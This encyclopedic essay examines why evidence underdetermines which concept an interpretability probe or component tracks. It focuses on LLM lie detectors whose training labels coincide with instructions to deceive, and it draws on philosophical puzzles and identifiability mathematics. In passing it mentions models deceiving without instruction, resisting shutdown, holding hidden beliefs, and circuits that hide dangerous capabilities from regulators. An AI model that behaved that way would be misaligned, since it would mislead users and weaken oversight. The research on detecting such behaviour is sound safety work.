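# Underdetermination of concept attribution in AI interpretability and evaluation

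## What it means to attribute a concept to a model

Researchers often describe language models in psychological terms. They report that a pattern of numbers inside a network represents deception, or that a model resisted shutdown out of self-preservation. Both are concept attributions, claims that a model's behaviour, or something inside the model, is about or driven by a named concept. The evidence for such a claim comes from a finite set of cases, and some other feature may have been present in those cases whenever the named one was. If so, the evidence fits either name equally well, which philosophers of science call underdetermination.

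In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompts that stated a fact, told the model to be honest or to deceive, and asked a question bearing on the fact. Luikham labelled each reply by the instruction that preceded it, then trained a small classifier to predict the label from the model's internal activations during the exchange. The classifier separated the two groups perfectly on held-out exchanges of the same kind. "Detects instructions to deceive" describes this performance as well as "detects deception" does, because every reply labelled "deceptive" followed an instruction to deceive.

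Lie detectors are often trained on data whose labels can be read off the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) identify several such detectors in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. One popular method, described in detail in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), uses the same factual sentence as the reply twice, once after a prompt to play an honest person and once after a prompt to play a deceptive one. The classifier learns to tell which prompt came before the sentence. One of the 306 training pairs in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) uses "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, France" as its dishonest reply. The sentence is true and counts as dishonest only because of the instruction before it.

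### Activations, features and probes

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers an internal layer produces for a given input are called that layer's activations. Researchers treat this long list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, which is why they speak of "directions" inside a model.

The word "feature" can mean a property that an input has or lacks, such as containing a negation, or a structure in the activations that corresponds to such a property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves the term for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect its expression. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any subspace of a model's internal representation,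 whether or not the subspace means anything. Under the survey's definition, calling a structure a feature already attributes a concept to it.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a fitted weight, then add up the products and a constant to get a score. The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

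Unlike a probe, which is trained on a label that a researcher has chosen, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. It learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites activations as a sum of a few of them. A person or another language model then looks at the texts on which a feature is active and proposes a description.

Both methods only observe the model, whereas an intervention deliberately changes its activations to see how the output changes. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations to shift the model's behaviour. In an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces part of the activations on one input with the values they take on another. Researchers can also edit the text instead of the activations, using counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs meant to differ in only one concept. For example, "Would recommend" and "I would recommend",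 a pair from *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026), differ in whether the reviewer refers to themselves and, ideally, in nothing about the opinion.

### Extension and intension

The extension of a concept is the set of cases to which it applies. Its intension is its meaning, which determines how the concept applies to cases nobody has observed. *The Arabic Ontology* (2022), a formal hierarchy of concepts for Arabic, adapts an exact definition from the ontology literature, in which the intension is a function that assigns to every possible state of affairs the set of things that fall under the concept in that state. Two concepts are the same only if they have the same instances in every state of affairs.

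A dataset covers a small part of that function. A concept's observed extension is the part of its extension that appears in the data. Two features are coextensive on a dataset if they are present in exactly the same items, whether or not they differ elsewhere. Philosophers have long argued over such pairs, and their standard example is creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys. In Luikham's instructed data, the features "the reply is deceptive" and "the prompt contains an instruction to deceive" are coextensive. Their intensions differ, since people and models can lie without being told to and can refuse to lie when told to.

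### The label-substitution argument

Let D be a dataset of n items. Write A(x) = 1 if the reply in item x is dishonest and 0 if it is honest; write B(x) = 1 if the prompt in x contains an instruction to deceive and 0 if it does not. Suppose that A(x) = B(x) for every x in D. To evaluate a detector s, a researcher computes some measure M from two lists, the detector's outputs and the labels:

M( s(x₁), …, s(xₙ) ; A(x₁), …, A(xₙ) ) = M( s(x₁), …, s(xₙ) ; B(x₁), …, B(xₙ) )

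The equality holds because the outputs on both sides are the same and the two lists of labels are identical. The argument holds for any M, so accuracy, AUROC and correlation are the same for A as for B, as is any other measure computed from the same outputs and labels.

The same substitution applies to training. If A and B have identical labels, the fitting procedure receives the same activations and labels for both and returns the same probe. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it in a game where a model reports a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu notes that equal labels do not imply that the network contains two different directions, and that the fitting problem may well have a unique solution. The open question is how to interpret the probe's score on items outside the fitting data.

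Methods that don't use labels have a similar problem. Joshi and colleagues discuss an autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts and has been proven, under stated assumptions, to recover whatever varies between them. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the autoencoder will not recover them separately.

Ten thousand more exchanges in which deception and instruction go together would narrow the error bars on the detector's score, but the labels for the two features would still be identical. A held-out test set from the same source has the same defect, so a perfect test result did not help settle what Luikham's classifier detects. A separating case would help, because it is an input on which one candidate feature is present and the other absent, so the two lists of labels differ.

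### Two datasets of a thousand prompts

Two binary features give four kinds of case. The table shows them for the lie detector, with the number of prompts of each kind in two invented datasets.

| | Instruction to deceive (B present) | No instruction to deceive (B absent) |
|---|---|---|
| **Dishonest reply (A present)** | Lies as told. Dataset 1: 500; dataset 2: 490 | Separating case: lies unbidden. Dataset 1: 0; dataset 2: 10 |
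| **Honest reply (A absent)** | Separating case: honest despite the instruction. Dataset 1: 0; dataset 2: 10 | Honest as expected. Dataset 1: 500; dataset 2: 490 |

A very crude B-detector could search the prompt for an instruction to deceive, without using the reply. Scored as a detector of dishonesty on dataset 1, it classifies all 1,000 items correctly, so its AUROC is 1.

On dataset 2 the model sometimes disobeys, and 20 of the 1,000 items are separating cases. The program gets all 20 wrong and the other 980 right, so it scores 98%, with an AUROC of 0.98. Jayabahu gives a general formula for how often the instruction label agrees with the label "the model lied". If the two instructions are equally frequent, the rate is ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive], where d is the share of lies under each instruction. Here d_honest is 0.02 and d_deceptive is 0.98, so the rate is 0.98.

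A real dishonesty detector that makes random errors on 2% of items would also average 98%. Because its errors are random, it would usually be right on 19 or 20 of the 20 separating cases, while the program is right on none. This difference is visible in a count by cell but not in the average. It matters in use because, as Luikham points out, deployed models that deceive do so without an instruction. The cell with 10 prompts in dataset 2 therefore represents nearly everything a monitor is meant to catch, and the program would catch none of it.

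### Filling the empty cells

Luikham collected cases for the upper right cell: scenarios with an incentive to deceive and no instruction, in which another language model judged whether each reply was deceptive. A probe that detected only the instruction should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on these cases. The probe trained on instructed data reached 0.918 at best, and a probe trained on uninstructed cases reached 0.981. This shows that the first probe responds to something besides the instruction, but not that it responds to deception in general. When Luikham trained classifiers to sort replies into fabrication, omission and honesty, the one trained on instructed data recognised 16% of the uninstructed fabrications, compared with 93% for the one trained on uninstructed data.

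Natarajan and colleagues give one example for the lower left cell. They told a model to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by omitting or downplaying information. Asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answered truthfully. The standard instruction-pair probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with prompts about overt lies did not. A probe that partly tracks instructions would make this mistake, though one reply is weak evidence. The example also comes from a different model and probe than Luikham's numbers, so the two findings can't be combined to judge any one detector.

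One practical reason these cells tend to stay empty is that a researcher has to know a case's label to train or test on it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently call deceptive or honest. Telling the model to lie is an easy way to get a label, but it also creates the coincidence.

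Features that usually but not always occur together cause a similar problem. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a finding from CelebA, a collection of face photographs in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. Researchers fitted nearly the same direction for "beard" and "necktie", and steering an image generator towards "necktie" also produced facial hair such as moustaches. Methods differ in how much overlap they can handle. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), probes recovered concepts about equally well until the correlation between them in the training data exceeded 0.5, after which they did worse.

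Even if a test set contains cases that separate two concepts, an evaluation may fail to distinguish them if its measure is insensitive to those cases. Klein gives a short proof. Let T be the target concept and N a nuisance attribute that may be correlated with it, each with value 0 or 1. Compare the scores s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, where α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, s₂ is 0 or 0.5 when the target is absent, and 1 or 1.5 when it is present. Every positive case still ranks above every negative one, so both scores have an AUROC of exactly 1, even on a dataset with many examples of each combination of T and N. Detecting N's contribution to s₂ requires holding T fixed and varying N.

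Klein trained probes to detect a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service, using data where it agreed with the reviewer's opinion of the food 90% of the time (a correlation of 0.8). On one model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewriting only what the review said about the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service, among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best. After training on data without the correlation, the shift for the most accurate probes fell to between 2% and 28%.

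### Behaviour, components and words

"The model represents deception" can answer any of three questions, and evidence on one of them is often weak evidence on the others.

One question is which feature the model's behaviour follows. If a model lies when, and only when, it is told to, its behaviour follows the instruction, and an evaluator can find this out from inputs and outputs alone.

Attributing a concept to a model can also mean claiming that an internal component tracks a particular feature. A model might well contain a direction that is active whenever its reply is false, whatever the prompt asked for. Finding such a direction does not show that the model uses it. Joshi and colleagues give refusal as an example. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer, but it is still unknown whether the layer computes refusal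 or only carries a trace of something earlier that causes both the activations and the refusal.

The last question is which word describes the behaviour or the component. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual sentences accounted for 2.5%. They concluded that instruction-pair probes capture deceptive intent. But a new prompt pair changes the wording of the instruction along with any intent it induces, so the percentages are consistent with probes that capture either one. Von Klinski and colleagues propose other things that lie detectors may track, including compliance with instructions and the likelihood of the reply. There may also be no existing word that fits. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network reuses across contexts and that have no natural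 human description.

More evidence can settle such a question only if it is the right kind of evidence. A question is identifiable from a given kind of data if that data fixes the answer uniquely or narrows it to a stated set of equivalent answers. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, however often one repeats this, but a magnet reveals it immediately.

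The filings are a case of underdetermination because the available evidence fits two or more incompatible attributions equally well, though another observation might show which is right. Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that no fact, observed or not, makes one of the attributions the right one.

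## Philosophical arguments about features that apply to the same things

Philosophers wrote about coextensive features long before researchers trained probes on neural networks. One further observation would settle some of their puzzles, as it would in the iron filings case. They designed others so that no observation could settle them, and there a researcher needs some other reason to prefer one name over another.

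### Hearts, kidneys and emeralds

The example of creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys comes from W. V. Quine's essay "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). Quine used it to argue against a proposed test of synonymy, under which two terms mean the same if swapping one for the other never makes a true sentence false. In a language that can only state which things have which properties, the heart and kidney terms pass that test if they apply to the same animals. Passing it therefore can't show whether two terms apply to the same things because of what they mean, as "bachelor" and "unmarried man" do, or because of a fact about animals. In the label-substitution argument, the same point applies to the columns of a dataset.

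Quine's pair, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys", shows that terms can apply to the same things but differ in meaning. It leaves open whether a test could reveal which of the two features a detector tracks. A patient who has lost both kidneys to surgery still has a heart, so the detector's response to that patient would be informative.

Nelson Goodman's example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) is harder to dismiss. His word "grue" applies to anything examined before some future date t if it is green, and to anything else if it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two generalisations imply different colours for emeralds first examined after t. Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who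 grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need a date to define "green".

A single emerald dug up after t is enough to tell green from grue, but one can always pick a later date and define a new predicate that fits all the evidence so far. Lie detectors have the same problem. If no conversation in a test set runs past 10,000 words, a detector of "deceptive up to 10,000 words and honest afterwards" gets the same score as a detector of deception. Goodman chose between predicates by favouring entrenched ones, which people have often used for prediction before. This favours "deceptive" over the invented rival but not over "instructed to deceive", which is an equally ordinary phrase.

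### Rabbits, sums and cows in the dark

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist learning an unknown language without an interpreter. When a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word might equally apply to undetached rabbit parts, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, so pointing at more rabbits doesn't distinguish between these translations. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but she must first translate the local word for "same". If she translates it as "part of the same animal as", she can still translate "gavagai" as "rabbit part". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct, so his claim is one of indeterminacy.

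Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a similar problem about rules, which Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, restate for language models. Suppose a person who has never added a number as large as 57 now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant another function, quus:

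x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has done fits both functions. 68 + 57 would be a separating case if the question were only what the person will answer next, but Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person's past made 125 the correct answer. One reply is that the person was all along disposed to say 125. Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so being disposed to give an answer doesn't make it correct. Barman and colleagues add that the sceptic can ask how anyone knows the disposition was to add and not to "quadd".

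They also report an experiment in which models trained on addition were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths used in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from the literature extended the range of lengths the models could handle, some considerably, but accuracy still dropped sharply beyond that range. Long sums are separating cases, and the models' errors on them rule out the claim that these models add correctly at every length. The errors do not resolve Kripke's sceptical problem, because one can describe the same outputs as faulty addition or as the correct results of some other function.

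Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem is how to tell whether a mental state is in error or has a different meaning. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue by Wentworth and Petersen, retells the problem for interpretability researchers. A state in an animal's head becomes active when the animal sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night. If the state means "horse", the animal has mistaken the cow for a horse. If the state means whatever it correlates with, it means "horse, or cow at night", and the animal has made no mistake. Further recordings will give a more exact list of what activates the state, but both readings fit any such list because they differ only over which items on it are errors.

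The problem affects how researchers interpret a network's components. They call a component polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth and Petersen point out that a true representation of horses might look polysemantic just because the network sometimes misclassifies cows as horses.

### A component that fires on lies and on role play

A component might fire both when a language model lies to a user and when it states a falsehood while playing a character at the user's request. Whether the role-played falsehood counts as a lie depends on the definition of lying. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe the usual philosophical account, in which lying means asserting something false without believing it. They list jokes, fiction and role play among the ways of saying something false without lying.

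Von Klinski and colleagues define lying relative to a model's "default belief". They sample five answers to a question under the ordinary assistant prompt, discard the question if the assistant's answer is factually wrong, and count any later answer that contradicts the default as a lie, including answers given in character. They discard these questions to test whether detectors can recover knowledge that the model demonstrably has. As a result, answers to the remaining questions contradict the default belief exactly when they are false.

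The table sets out four candidate names for the component and the kinds of reply to which each applies.

| Kind of reply | Component | "Dishonest" | "Dishonest or in character" | "Contrary to default belief" | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to the user | Fires | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Falsehood in character | Fires | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sincere true statement | Silent | No | No | No | No |
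| True statement in character | Untested | No | Yes | No | No |
| Honest mistake | Untested | No | No | No | Yes |

Testing the last two rows would narrow the candidates considerably. Suppose the component fires on true statements made in character and stays silent on honest mistakes. Then "contrary to default belief" and "false" no longer fit, and "dishonest or in character" matches every firing. But "dishonest" also survives if all the role-play firings count as errors. This is Fodor's problem, and no further list of firings will solve it. Theories of content are attempts to identify something else that could settle which concept the component represents.

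### Causes, functions and history

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects this idea with probing. If a probe can predict a property from a model's activations, that is evidence that the activations carry information about the property. In Fred Dretske's strict sense, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Meaning cannot be information of this kind, because then no state could be wrong. A component that is active both when a model is dishonest and when it is in character would have to mean "dishonest or in character".

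Dretske's solution was that a state acquires its meaning during a learning period and can misfire afterwards. Fodor objected that if a cow had wandered past on a dark night during that period, the state would have fired then too. He proposed a different test, asymmetric dependence, under which the state means "horse" if cows trigger it only because horses do, while horses would still trigger it if cows didn't. A researcher could apply this test to the component by retraining the model until the component ignored lies, checking whether it still fired on role play, and then trying the reverse. If the response to role play depended on the response to lies and not the other way round, the component would mean "dishonest".

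However, horses and cows both trigger the animal's state by looking like a horse. If that look stopped triggering the state, horses and cows would stop triggering it too, so the state more plausibly means "horse-like look" than "horse". Lies and role play might also activate the component through a shared cue, such as a statement the model would not make by default.

In Ruth Millikan's theory, what a state represents depends on what it was selected for. Wentworth and Petersen use the heart as an example. Its function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped ancestral animals survive and the noise did not. A heart that stops pumping has failed at its function. Likewise, a state whose function is to signal horses fails when a cow triggers it, even if cows regularly do. On this view, an interpretability researcher should ask what training optimised a component for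 as well as what activates it now. Wentworth doubts the theory is right, but values it because it allows that a network can be wrong, which methods based on correlation do not.

The imagined component's function may depend on the stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and both liars and fictional characters say things that the surrounding story contradicts. Anticipating either kind of statement would improve the model's predictions, so the component's function would plausibly cover both. Later training against deception could narrow that function. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, observes that current models go through training stages with different objectives, which makes it harder to infer a function from the training history.

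Appeals to selection also have trouble distinguishing between features that coincided during selection. Frogs snap at flies, and in the ponds where frogs evolved, flies were both food and small dark moving things. Millikan looks at how the rest of the frog uses the signal, which favours "food", while Karen Neander looks at what the detector responds to, which favours "small, dark and moving". A model trained where lies and instructions to lie always coincide presents the same problem, since training would have rewarded a component equally for tracking either.

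A third family of theories explains what a word refers to by the history of its use. In *Naming and Necessity* (lectures given in 1970), Kripke argued that a name refers to whatever its chain of users leads back to, even if its current users are mostly wrong about it. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever adapt this approach to AI by removing assumptions that fit only human speakers. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that gives mortgage applicants credit scores. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. With other training data, the same initial network might have learned to predict people's favourite films. On Cappelen and Dever's account, SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of its history.

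The account suits a probe trained on human judgements of lying, but it is harder to apply to an internal component. When Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its output of 13,483 means, the bank insists that it means nothing by itself. A component found by a sparse autoencoder has no history of labelling either. Where there are labels, their history includes any coincidence in them. Luikham's labels, for example, trace back to the instruction at least as directly as to the deception.

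Kripke also gave his own sceptic a social reply, that 125 is correct because it survives checking and correction by a community. Barman and colleagues doubt that this transfers well to models. Other speakers can keep correcting a person, while a model under test is only compared with a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. Shared practice also doesn't settle which capacity inside the model produced the answer. A researcher could learn from it that role play isn't lying, since people don't use the word that way, but not whether the component has misclassified role play.

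### Naturalness, interpretation and convenience

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), David Lewis responded to grue and quus by arguing that some properties are more natural than others, in the sense that the things that share them really resemble one another. When use alone leaves several candidate meanings, the most natural one is correct, so people mean green and plus. This is a strong answer to invented alternatives such as "deceptive up to 10,000 words". It does little to distinguish having a heart from having kidneys, since both properties are natural, or deception from compliance with an instruction.

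Lewis's rule of preferring more natural concepts would favour "dishonest" over "dishonest or in character", but "insincere" covers both lies and role play and may be just as natural. A critic can also ask whether naturalness should be judged by what people find simple or by what a network learns easily. Experiments could test whether these differ.

Lewis had also described a way to interpret a whole person at once. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), he asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and what his words meant. Donald Davidson, whose 1973 article gave the project its name, let the interpreter use only behaviour as evidence. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes a version for AI that starts from a system's weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant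 facts about its surroundings. The goal is a running log of what the system believes, wants and intends.

Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active in a model isn't enough to establish what proposition it represents. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". He also discusses a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that researchers named "sycophancy". Someone can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept, so the feature may mark a disposition of the model rather than a concept it is using. The same may be true of the component that fires on lies, whether or not role play counts as an error.

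An interpreter of this kind would look at everything the model does around a role-played falsehood. If the model drops the character when the user asks a serious question, and never acts as though the user believed the story, then it is not trying to mislead anyone, and calling the reply dishonest makes the rest of its behaviour harder to explain. This establishes that the model is not lying, but not whether the component has wrongly registered a lie or correctly registered something broader. To settle that, the interpretation must also cover what later processing does with the signal. Even then, Chalmers concedes, theories based on use often leave the content indeterminate. Identifiability theorems make this indeterminacy precise.

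Frances Egan accepts this indeterminacy. She holds that a description such as "represents flies" is a gloss that scientists put on an internal mechanism because it helps them explain what the organism does. Similarly, an auditor might gloss a model component as "deception" and a game designer might gloss the same component as "in character", without either necessarily discovering a further fact about it. The view suits a field in which several projects use the same component. It also weakens any warning based on a component's label, because "the model represents deception" would partly reflect the auditor's interests.

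This approach assumes that the mechanism is real even if the gloss isn't. Mace's *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* questions that assumption. Philosophers call the pattern that carries a content its vehicle. Scientists usually show that a pattern is real by finding it again with another method or in another brain, which requires knowing which similarities count. The vehicle might be a neuron's individual spikes, their timing or their average rate. Neuroscientists get round this by averaging and smoothing until the patterns match. Mace thinks this is good scientific practice but doesn't show that the vehicles are real independently of the choices neuroscientists make when they do it.

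Unlike neuroscientists, interpretability researchers can record every activation exactly, but they still have to decide whether directions found in two layers or two training runs are the same component. Mallory argues against expecting one answer in *Formats of representation in large language models*, because a network may contain several kinds of representational vehicle.

### Harding's three conditions

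Chalmers sorts most of these theories by two principles, information (what makes a state active) and use (what the state then causes). He thinks neither is enough alone, since the information principle works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy. Harding turns both principles into tests for neural networks and adds a third condition.

Harding defines a task as a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. She says that a pattern of activations h in a network represents a property Z if h carries information about Z, the network uses that information to do the task, and h could in principle misrepresent Z. She includes the last condition to explain failures. In one example, a model wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation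 makes sense only if the model can represent a noun as a verb.

The information condition has an exact form. Let H(Z) be the uncertainty about Z before one sees the activations, and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information that h carries about Z is then

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

A probe's expected cross-entropy loss, which penalises it for giving the correct label a low probability, is at least the conditional entropy H(Z | h). The mutual information I(Z; h) is therefore at least H(Z) minus that loss, so a lower loss gives a higher minimum. To test whether the network uses this information, the researcher alters the activations so that every plausible probe for Z becomes less certain, leaves them otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the network does worse at its task.

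Suppose that Z and another property, Z′, are coextensive on D. By the label-substitution argument, they share their probes, so h carries the same amount of information about both. An intervention that makes probes for Z less certain does the same to probes for Z′, and an error about Z on any input in D is also an error about Z′. Z therefore meets each of the three conditions exactly when Z′ does. This follows because Harding defines the conditions relative to a task, a deliberate choice that lets her avoid the debate over how a network's states come to be about the world. A researcher would have to enlarge D to separate the two properties.

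The condition about misrepresentation is disputed. Harding needs it to explain why a network fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it from an otherwise similar list, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a particular task. Chalmers thinks a good theory of content should allow for error, but he doesn't treat the possibility of error as helping to determine content. If he is right, the condition rules out pure correlation as a theory of meaning but does not help us decide between "dishonest" and "dishonest or in character".

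### Looking for a model's beliefs

On the usual account, lying depends on what the speaker believes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined two ways of reading a model's beliefs from its activations. One is to train probes on statements labelled true or false. Researchers can only use statements whose labels are beyond dispute, and they argue that this restriction makes it almost inevitable that other properties will coincide with truth in the dataset. A probe that seems to detect truth could equally be detecting "true and easy to verify online", "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community". Researchers can rule out some of these alternatives by adding statements, but ruling out all of them would require statements that nobody can label with confidence.

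They tested the method on Meta's LLaMA 30b. Probes trained on other subjects judged scientific statements with 81% to 83% accuracy, depending on the layer. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the same approach scored between 37% and 41%. A probe for "true and contains no negation" would call every negated sentence false and score about 50%. Scores well below 50% suggest the probes often gave a negated sentence the verdict that was correct for the original. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. Negation is an easy way to test whether a probe tracks truth or something that only coincides with it on other statements, and the results count strongly against calling these probes detectors of truth.

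The other method, contrast-consistent search, uses no labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation confident scores that add up to one, as their probabilities should. In Levinstein and Herrmann's reconstruction, the probes met this requirement almost perfectly but classified statements as true or false with 50% to 57% accuracy. At one layer, the probe had learned to detect the word "not". It gave sentences without a negation an average score of 0.99 and negated ones an average of 0.01, although about half of each group was true.

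A better way of hiding the grammar might prevent that particular failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann have a more general argument. Let P be any property of a sentence x, such as being commonly believed. Then

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

The score for "true and commonly believed" is therefore as coherent as the score for truth. Checking more laws of probability would rule out some choices of P but leave many others.

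Even an accurate probe might not reveal a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor who makes excellent forecasts by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. The investor's forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them and trades on his own. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt Harding's condition that the system itself must use the information. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they propose that a belief-like representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across domains and used by the model. Williams and colleagues report that they treat these conditions as matters of degree. Testing for uniformity requires cases from more domains, so this condition is the most likely to expose a feature that coincides with truth in only one.

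### When the choice of name does not matter

A reader's comment on Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue proposes a solution that needs no theory of functions. Suppose the animal's "horse" state fires at a cow in the dark. If the animal then confidently expects a torch to show a horse, it has made a mistake, which the torch will reveal. If it expects a horse or a cow with equal confidence, "horse or cow at night" is a good description of the state. On this view, once we know everything the animal will predict, there is no further question about which word is right.

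The same test works for the component. If its firing during role play leads the model to treat the user as someone it is misleading, for instance by protecting the falsehood after the game ends, the component has wrongly registered a lie. If the model goes on to treat role play and lying differently, the broader name is accurate. If two names lead to the same predictions in every case anyone will meet, a researcher can use either. A publisher who wants to remove all false statements from a model's output, role-played or not, does not need to answer the philosophical question.

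However, which cases matter depends on how people use the component. Williams and colleagues describe three hypothetical circuits that withhold information. One hides dangerous capabilities from regulators, another suppresses the home addresses of public figures, and a third declines to diagnose chest pain and sends the user to emergency care. The label "withholds information" predicts the behaviour of all three, but a developer who removed every circuit with that label would make the model safer by removing the first and more dangerous by removing the other two.

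The cases that matter for choosing a name can also change after the name is in use. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models prompted with various motives to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. He then tested them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which he had verified in the models' written reasoning. Every detector that relied on activations or word probabilities got much worse. Only a judge that read the reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and Cooney warns that his verification method favoured it. The drop doesn't show what the other detectors had been tracking, since the extra training may also have changed how the models represent lies. But nobody had needed to choose between "detects lying" and a narrower name for the prompted lies, and the choice now matters to an auditor looking for hidden beliefs.

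## Mathematical results on what data can and cannot identify

In a small enough problem, one can count exactly how many descriptions fit the evidence. Suppose each of four properties can be present or absent in an input, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible cases. A rule for when a component fires gives yes or no for each case, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. A researcher who observes 10 different cases learns 10 of the answers and leaves six open, so 2⁶ = 64 rules still fit. For each unobserved case, the component fires under 32 of those rules and doesn't fire under the other 32, so the observations alone give no reason to expect either outcome.

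Even a large amount of data can leave many rules to choose from. With 20 binary properties there are 1,048,576 possible cases, and a researcher who had observed a million of them would still have 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ rules consistent with the observations.

In practice a researcher considers only a few candidates. Each candidate predicts yes or no for each case, so c cases produce at most 2ᶜ patterns of answers. Distinguishing k candidates therefore takes at least log₂(k) cases. For example, with four properties there are eight rules that depend on a single property, four that fire if it is present and four that fire if it is absent. Three cases can distinguish all eight: one with no properties, one with only the third and fourth, and one with only the second and fourth.

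Badly chosen cases do much worse. The first two properties agree in 8 of the 16 cases, so a researcher could observe half of the cases and still not know which of the two the component tracks. Luikham's instructed data has this defect because deception and the instruction to deceive agree in every case.

Separating the candidates may also take more than the minimum number of cases, depending on which cases are available. The component that fires on lies and role play has four candidate names: "dishonest", "dishonest or in character", "contrary to default belief" and "false". Two cases would be enough in principle, but separating all four names takes three of the five kinds of reply discussed earlier. A falsehood in character separates "dishonest" from the rest, a true statement in character picks out "dishonest or in character", and an honest mistake picks out "false". In general, k different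 candidates never need more than k − 1 well-chosen cases, because each new case can split at least one group that was still tied.

### Equivalence classes

The 64 surviving rules form an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available kind of data cannot tell apart. To state this exactly, let P_h be the distribution of data that hypothesis h predicts. Two hypotheses h and h′ are equivalent if P_h = P_h′. A quantity τ is identifiable if equivalent hypotheses always agree on it:

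P_h = P_h′ implies τ(h) = τ(h′)

In the counting example, the component's responses to the 10 observed cases are identifiable, but its responses to the other six are not. Identifiability is defined by comparing whole distributions, so collecting more data of the same kind can't make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable.

Some ambiguities are harmless. If two analyses recover the same concepts but number them differently or measure them in different units, they agree on everything of interest. Mathematicians call concepts identifiable "up to permutation and scaling" when these are the only ambiguities left.

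### Rotating two hidden factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, showed that methods that learn without labels face a more serious ambiguity, the mixing of factors. They assume that a few hidden factors, such as an object's position and colour, generate each observation. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of its components. They proved that any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be mixed in infinitely many ways into new factors that have the same distribution, with every new factor depending on every old one.

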